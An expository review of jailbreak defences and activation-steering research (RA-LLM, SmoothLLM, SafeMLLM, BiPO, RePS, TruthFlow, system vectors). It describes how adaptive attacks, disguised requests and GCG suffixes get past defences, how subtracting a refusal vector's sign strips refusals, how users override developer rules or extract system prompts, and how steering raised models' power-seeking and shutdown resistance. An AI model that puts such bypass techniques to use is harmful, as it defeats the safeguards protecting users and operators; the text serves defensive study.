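An attacker can also leave the plain request out. Work by Chen's own group suggests that this is a serious gap. In *WordGame*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that disguising the request got past the safety training of leading open and closed models more often than earlier jailbreaks did. Deleting tokens from a disguised request damages the disguise without revealing what it hides. RA-LLM might still reject some of these requests by accident, since a model that can't follow a garbled message may apologise, and the check would count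 the apology as a refusal. But the theorem doesn't cover these requests, because it assumes that the jailbreak contains the plain request.

### Adaptive attacks on RA-LLM

An attacker who knows about RA-LLM will try to write a jailbreak that survives deletion. Cao and colleagues tried three such adaptive attacks. In the first, they repeated the adversarial text so that deletion would be less likely to destroy every copy of it. With five repetitions, the success rate fell from 11% to 3% against RA-LLM and from 100% to 31% against the undefended model. About one in ten of the jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model got past RA-LLM with or without repetition, so repetition mostly weakened the attack, and the test provided little evidence about the defence.

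They also ran AutoDAN and TAP directly against RA-LLM, so that the attacks could adjust to its responses, and neither found a working prompt. They suspect that RA-LLM's fixed refusal message gave the attacks no information about which changes were improvements. They also altered GCG to delete 30% of the tokens at random during its search, and the search failed to make progress.

These failures are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Ordinary AutoDAN prompts, written without any knowledge of the defence, beat RA-LLM 42% of the time on Vicuna and 17% on Guanaco. An adaptive attacker could have used the same prompts, so a version that scored zero was far from the best available attack. As with the image defences that RayS exposed, the zero may only reflect a poor search. Cao and colleagues themselves attribute it to the search having no direction to follow, and a different search might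 avoid that obstacle.

Later work gives more reason to doubt jailbreak defences in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A low attack success rate on fixed prompts should therefore be treated as an estimate only for attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

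### Independent tests of similar defences

RA-LLM most closely resembles SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's answers. *CCJA* (2025), a paper about a new attack, reports that SmoothLLM works well against GCG but is weaker against fluent, coherent jailbreaks.

The most detailed audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. It concentrated on semantic jailbreaks, which read like normal requests and have no separate piece of adversarial text to remove. The defences included SmoothLLM and a method that hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps before a vote, but not RA-LLM.

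Changing characters at random raised the success rate of the jailbreaks. A perplexity filter caught none in 3,000 trials. Pratap and colleagues trace the failures to the defences' built-in assumptions about attacks. For example, SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee applies if changing a limited number of characters in a suffix breaks the jailbreak, but a fluent request has no such suffix. The masking method depends on the model removing the harmful content when it fills the gaps, but the model can restore the meaning along with the missing words. The researchers also found that, for a given kind of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

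The attackers in this audit didn't know which defence they faced, so the defences failed against attacks that weren't tailored to them. The result doesn't transfer directly to RA-LLM, which rejects a request after five refusals in 20, about half as many as a majority vote needs. RA-LLM also did well against the five role-play prompts of 2023, but those wrapped a long story around a plainly worded harmful question, which deletion could expose. When the harmful meaning is spread through the whole request, RA-LLM has the same difficulty as the other methods.

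In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that models behave unpredictably on damaged text because their training data contained so little of it, and that methods such as SmoothLLM refuse too many harmless requests as a result. Their method damages each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before passing it to the model. They report better safety and usefulness than earlier defences, including under adaptive attacks.

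Their theorem applies to any defence that takes a majority vote over altered copies. If α is the chance that the model refuses one copy, the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε when

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n).

With 20 copies and a target of 95%, α must be at least 0.77. Replacing the majority threshold of 1/2 with RA-LLM's 0.2 lowers that minimum to about 0.47. But the theorem takes α as given, so voting makes refusal reliable only if individual copies are already refused often enough. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage, but it may hardly rise at all for a fluent jailbreak that survives paraphrasing.

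### Training multimodal models against jailbreaks

A defence can instead act inside the model, either by steering its activations or by retraining it. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMLLM, a method that retrains models that take both images and text. Chen is fifth of the six authors, several of whom had earlier attacked such models in VLATTACK and VQAttack. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

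SafeMLLM is a form of adversarial training. Each round begins with an attack on the current model. The method places eight adjustable vectors before a harmful question and eight after it, in the form in which the model represents words internally, and tunes them until the model tends to agree to the request. It then updates the model so that it refuses despite them. If P stands for the added vectors and θ for the model's parameters, each round looks for

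P* = the P that minimises L_attack(P, θ),

and then changes θ to reduce

L_defence(P*, θ) + L_utility(θ).

L_attack is low when the model is likely to begin an agreeable answer and unlikely to refuse. L_defence is low in the opposite case. L_utility measures the model's error on ordinary questions about pictures, and is included so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The vectors stand in for both adversarial images and adversarial text, because the model turns both into the same kind of internal representation. Using the vectors instead of optimising a whole image cut a round of training from 264 seconds to 39 on one model, which represents a picture as 576 vectors. Training a model with SafeMLLM took about four hours on one graphics processor, with 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless pairs of pictures and questions.

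In the 2025 preprint, Yin and colleagues tested six attacks on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. SafeMLLM cut the average success rate of an attack using adversarial images from 64% to 1.5%, that of GCG from 59% to zero and that of AutoDAN from 81% to 0.2%. With the best competing method, which trained only the language part of each model, the image attack still succeeded 20% of the time and AutoDAN 26%. SafeMLLM also blocked nearly all attacks that put a harmful question in the picture itself, although its training contained no such pictures.

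These figures are much lower than RA-LLM's, but the tests differ. For RA-LLM, the researchers optimised a separate GCG suffix for each request, whereas the GCG attack on SafeMLLM required a single suffix that worked on 100 new requests, which is harder. The image attack, though, had access to the retrained model's gradients. Still, the attacks were existing ones at their usual settings, and none was designed around SafeMLLM's training.

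The training did little harm to the models' overall usefulness. On MM-Vet, a set of 217 questions about pictures, five of the six models scored slightly higher after training and one slightly lower. But three models became worse at reading text in pictures. InstructBLIP-7B's score for this skill fell from 22.6 to 13.5 and MiniGPT-4-13B's from 14.2 to 9.3, while both LLaVA models held steady. Someone who wants a model to read receipts or road signs would notice the difference, even though it doesn't show in the overall score.

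The utility term was essential for two of the three 13-billion-parameter models. Without it, InstructBLIP's average helpfulness score dropped from 7.3 to 2.0 out of 10, and MiniGPT-4's from 6.8 to 2.1. One model trained without the term refused on safety grounds to count the sinks in a photograph of a bathroom.

SafeMLLM changes the model's parameters, so its protection stays with a downloaded copy, unlike RA-LLM's. But adversarial training against altered inputs does not guarantee that the model will still refuse after retraining.

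## Steering a model's behaviour with BiPO

SafeMLLM makes a model safer by changing its parameters, whereas steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the numbers that the model computes as it processes and generates text. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a steering method called bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. Chen is the last author of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. BiPO is meant to let people adjust a model's behaviour by degrees without retraining the model for each person.

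### Activations and steering vectors

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer computes a new list from them. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 entries. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, which the person running the model adds to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

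The multiplier α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction.

The difficulty is finding a v that corresponds to a particular behaviour. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the main earlier method, starts with several hundred multiple-choice questions. For each question p, one option shows the target behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Researchers append the letter of the first option, c₊, to one copy of the question and the letter of the second, c₋, to another. They then record the activations A at that letter and compute

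v = average over all questions of [A(p, c₊) − A(p, c₋)].

The two prompts in a pair differ by only one token, so the subtraction should cancel the subject of the question and leave the difference between the behaviours.

Cao and colleagues noticed that the model often contradicted the appended answer when it continued the text. In one question meant to bring out wealth-seeking, someone has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly or tell the authorities. The researchers appended the letter of the option to keep it and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, but Llama 2 still advised against keeping the gold. They saw this kind of contradiction in every example in the jailbreak training data.

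If the model rejects an answer right after reading it, its activations at that answer's letter may represent the answer it has read rather than a readiness to act on it. This explanation is plausible, but BiPO's better results can't confirm it on their own, because BiPO also learns from complete responses instead of single letters, which could account for some of the improvement.

### From preference optimisation to BiPO

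BiPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on pairs of responses. Each training example has a question q, a response r₊ that shows the target behaviour and a response r₋ that shows the opposite. DPO assumes that every response has a reward R, and that a person prefers r₊ with probability

σ(R₊ − R₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate the rewards. They then trained the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original version, with a number β setting the penalty for moving away. If π is the model that strikes the best balance and π₀ is the original, then

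R(q, r) = β ln[π(r | q) / π₀(r | q)] + a term that depends only on q.

That last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore do without a reward model and directly minimise

−ln σ(β ln[π(r₊ | q) / π₀(r₊ | q)] − β ln[π(r₋ | q) / π₀(r₋ | q)]).

In DPO, training changes the parameters of π. BiPO freezes them and trains only v, at a single layer, so π is the model with v added and π₀ is the same model without it. Let ρ₊(v) be the logarithm of how many times likelier the target response becomes when v is added, and ρ₋(v) the same for its opposite. The loss for one example is

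−ln σ(dβ[ρ₊(dv) − ρ₋(dv)]),

where d is +1 or −1, chosen at random at each training step. When d is +1, the loss falls as v makes the target response likelier and its opposite less likely. When d is −1, the model receives −v, and the loss falls as the opposite response becomes likelier. This is meant to make −v represent the opposite behaviour, so that one vector can push both ways.

Training starts at v = 0, where the steered and unsteered models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that with d = +1 a later v gives log-ratios of +1 for the target response and −1 for its opposite. Steering has then made the target about 2.7 times as likely and the opposite about 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the value Cao and colleagues used, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.2), or about 0.598.

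At v = 0 the gradient is the same for either value of the random sign d, because d appears twice and cancels. The sign starts to matter only as v grows and the effects of v and −v are no longer equal and opposite.

### Tests on Llama 2 and Mistral

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models from 2023 that are far behind current ones. For power-seeking, they trained the vector on 642 pairs and tested it on 200 open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (clearly rejecting the power on offer) to 4 (accepting it without considering the ethical risks). Llama 2's average score was 1.2 at a multiplier of −1, 1.67 without steering and 2.38 at +1. BiPO also produced a wider range of scores than CAA on the other three traits tested: wealth-seeking, resistance to being shut down and willingness to accept new goals.

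Larger multipliers had stronger effects but changed more than the intended trait. Llama 2 gave a hedged answer at a multiplier of +1 when asked whether it would like to be President of the United States. At +2, it answered yes and described itself as an American. With the survival vector at +2, its answer to a question about wiping its memory included stage directions for crying and sobbing. These are single examples, but they suggest that doubling the multiplier doesn't simply double the same trait.

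On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, BiPO improved both models while the earlier methods had little effect. Cao and colleagues also trained a vector for hallucination, or making up facts. Llama 2 agreed that NATO was a multinational rock band when they added the vector and denied it when they subtracted the vector. On another four-point scale, where 1 means no hallucination, Llama 2 scored 1.37 unsteered and 2.64 at +1. The unsteered score was already close to the minimum, so on these questions the vector could increase hallucination much more than it could reduce it.

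To check whether steering damaged general knowledge, the researchers used 1,710 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Llama 2 got 45.9% right without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with the four personality vectors at multipliers of −1 or +1. Mistral's accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. They did not run this test with the hallucination vector, which seems the most likely to affect knowledge, or with the larger multipliers that produced the strangest answers.

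Vectors trained on Llama 2 also worked on two models fine-tuned from it, Vicuna and a Chinese version of Llama 2. The vectors steered answers to questions in Chinese even though the training pairs were in English. Adversarial perturbations had similarly transferred from public vision-language models to their fine-tuned copies.

The researchers also added the power-seeking vector to the wealth-seeking vector, and the vector for accepting new goals to the hallucination vector. The table gives Llama 2's average scores with a multiplier of +1.

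| Behaviour scored | No vector | Its own vector | Both vectors in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting new goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

Cao and colleagues call this synergy, and it shows that the vectors keep working when combined. But it also means the effect of one setting depends on the others. It isn't obvious why a vector for accepting new goals makes a model invent more facts. Perhaps both vectors partly encode a tendency to agree with any suggestion in the question.

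### Steering refusals in both directions

Cao and colleagues trained another vector on harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. They tested it on Llama 2 with 100 new requests. Jailbreaks made with GCG, the suffix search also used to test RA-LLM, succeeded 16% of the time on the unsteered model. Subtracting the vector cut this to 0%, while subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16%.

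The test of the defence was easy because the researchers had optimised the suffixes against the unsteered model, whereas an adaptive attacker would optimise them against the steered one. The usefulness tests covered only the personality vectors, so they didn't measure how often a model steered towards refusal still answers harmless requests. It might refuse many of them.

Adding the same vector had the opposite effect. Llama 2 went from answering none of the harmful requests without a suffix to answering 73% of them.

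Anyone who can choose the sign of this vector can therefore remove refusals as easily as strengthen them. A company that hosts a model can set the sign on its own servers and let users adjust only harmless traits, within tested limits. Even then, it should check how each of those vectors affects refusals, since the combined vectors changed behaviours they hadn't been trained on. Anyone running an open-weight model can add any vector, so steering towards refusal, like RA-LLM, protects only a hosted service.

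### How precise the control is

The BiPO paper presents the method as a way to meet individual users' needs precisely, but its experiments involved no users, and several of the traits came from a dataset about risks from advanced AI. *Steerable Chatbots* came closer to testing personal use, with 14 people using three chatbot interfaces that steered activations towards their preferences. It found steering effective, but people preferred different interfaces depending on how much they valued control, transparency and ease of use. The study was too small to show much about how well steering would suit people in general.

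Users can also ask for a different style in the prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that asks a model to work a given concept into its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so failing on any one brought it close to 0. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, prompting scored 1.075. Steering at layer 20 scored 0.217 with a BiPO vector and 0.322 with a simple average of activation differences, a method much like CAA.

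Wu and colleagues gave BiPO the same tuning budget as the other training methods, so careless settings probably don't explain its low score. But the task differed from that of Cao and colleagues, who wanted a model to lean towards one of two reasonable answers. AxBench may require, for example, a programming answer that mentions apple trees. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO struggles with such unusual behaviour because it compares the steered model with the original.

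The loss function shows how that could happen. Suppose the original model gives the target response a log-probability 100 lower than that of the ordinary response. Once training has closed half of this gap, β times the difference in log-ratios is 5, and the loss pushes v only about 1% as hard as at the start. But the target response is still e⁵⁰ times less likely than the ordinary one. Because BiPO's loss measures improvement over the original model, the push can fade long before the model would actually produce the target response.

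Wu and colleagues' method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops this comparison. It directly raises the steered model's probability of the target response, and gives that response more weight if it was unlikely under the original model. For the reverse direction, RePS trains the model with any activation along v removed, instead of relying on −v to produce the opposite behaviour. A RePS vector scored 0.892 in the same test. Prompting also remained ahead on the larger models, with 1.547 to 1.269 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

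Vectors did better than written instructions when users tried to override the developer's rules. Wu and colleagues told models to avoid certain behaviours, such as including a particular kind of text, and then had users ask the models to ignore the instruction. On the 27-billion-parameter model, an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275 out of 2, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models follow instructions better, which made them more vulnerable to this attack. A vector contains no text that users can tell the model to ignore, so it may suit an operator's fixed rules better than a user's changing preferences.

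Tests on commercial models also favoured prompting. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) reported using the method on Google's Gemini 1.5. Steering at first raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10%, but after Google updated the models, prompting improved enough that steering no longer beat it. They ended the project and called the result largely negative. Results from a few models are a weak guide to steering methods in general. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other methods on up to 36 models and found that their effects varied substantially.

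Precision also depends on what else a vector changes. BiPO normally alters all 4,096 activations. In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) argue that this mixes features relevant to the behaviour with others that only accompany it. Their variant, CAS-BiPO, learns a mask m along with v and adds α(m ⊙ v), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A penalty pushes most entries of the mask towards zero, so the vector changes fewer activations.

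At a multiplier of 2, CAS-BiPO scored 2.86 to 2.87 for power-seeking, compared with 2.94 for ordinary BiPO. It used about a third of the activations for power-seeking; the 10–30% figures in the abstract were targets. Much of an ordinary BiPO vector therefore seems unnecessary for its intended effect.

The evidence that the unnecessary part does harm is weaker. Doan and colleagues report that a mask covering 26.7% of the activations contained 94.3% of the change one layer later. But each layer passes its activations on to the next and adds to them, so the entries the vector altered would be expected to change most anyway. Stronger evidence is that CAS-BiPO suppressed wealth-seeking further, to about 1.13 compared with 1.40. The paper didn't test whether it also preserved more of the model's general abilities.

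Their jailbreak test shows that the control can be coarse. With ordinary BiPO steering Mistral towards refusal, attacks succeeded 82% of the time at a multiplier of 1 and never at 2. With CAS-BiPO, the success rates were 49% and about 2%. Someone adjusting either vector would have to test each setting, because a modest change in the multiplier can switch the model from answering most harmful requests to refusing nearly all.

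### TruthFlow and system vectors

BiPO learns one vector for a behaviour and applies it to every question. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), with Chen again as last author, questioned whether this suits truthfulness. For many questions, they compared Llama 2's average activations over a correct answer with those over an incorrect one. The differences tended to point in a common direction, but for some questions they pointed the other way, so a single vector would push the model towards the wrong answer on those questions.

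TruthFlow generates a new vector for each question. The researchers compute a correction c from activation differences like those just described, and let h be the model's activations at the end of the question. They then train a small network on points along the straight line

zₜ = (1 − t)h + tc, for t from 0 to 1,

to predict the direction of travel, c − h. Given a new question, the network starts from its h and follows the predicted directions to an estimated correction. TruthFlow then keeps only the part of this vector that lies along the main directions found in the training corrections, which removes some detail specific to individual questions, and adds the result to the activations. The method thus returns to activation differences, as in CAA, but measures them over whole answers.

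On TruthfulQA, TruthFlow raised the share of truthful answers by 2 to 13 percentage points on all six models tested. But when Wang and colleagues trained it on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other sets of questions, Llama 3's truthfulness rose by less than one point on each. An earlier steering method made the model worse on all three, so TruthFlow was at least safer to use on new questions, but it seems to have learned mainly to avoid the kinds of misconception in TruthfulQA.

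Chen's group also used steering to hide a developer's instructions. Many applications put a system prompt before the user's text to tell the model what role to play and what rules to follow. Users can sometimes trick the model into repeating this prompt, and a competitor could use the leaked text to copy the application. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prompt with a system vector, so the model has no prompt to repeat.

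They train the vector with BiPO's objective, but without the random sign. The preferred response is the one the model gives with the written system prompt, and the rejected response is the one it gives without the prompt. This trains the vector to reproduce the prompt's effect. In tests with five applications, models using the vector followed the developer's instructions nearly as well as they did with the written prompt.

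Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the similarity between the leaked text and the real prompt from 1 to 10. Under the attack that worked best on an undefended Llama-2-7B, the system vector cut the average from 6.14 to 1.32. Against simpler attacks, the scores with the vector were higher, about 2.7 to 3.4. Removing the prompt's text prevents exact copying, but the model still behaves as the prompt directed, so its answers can reveal what the instructions were about. The researchers also assume that attackers can see only the model's replies, not its parameters.
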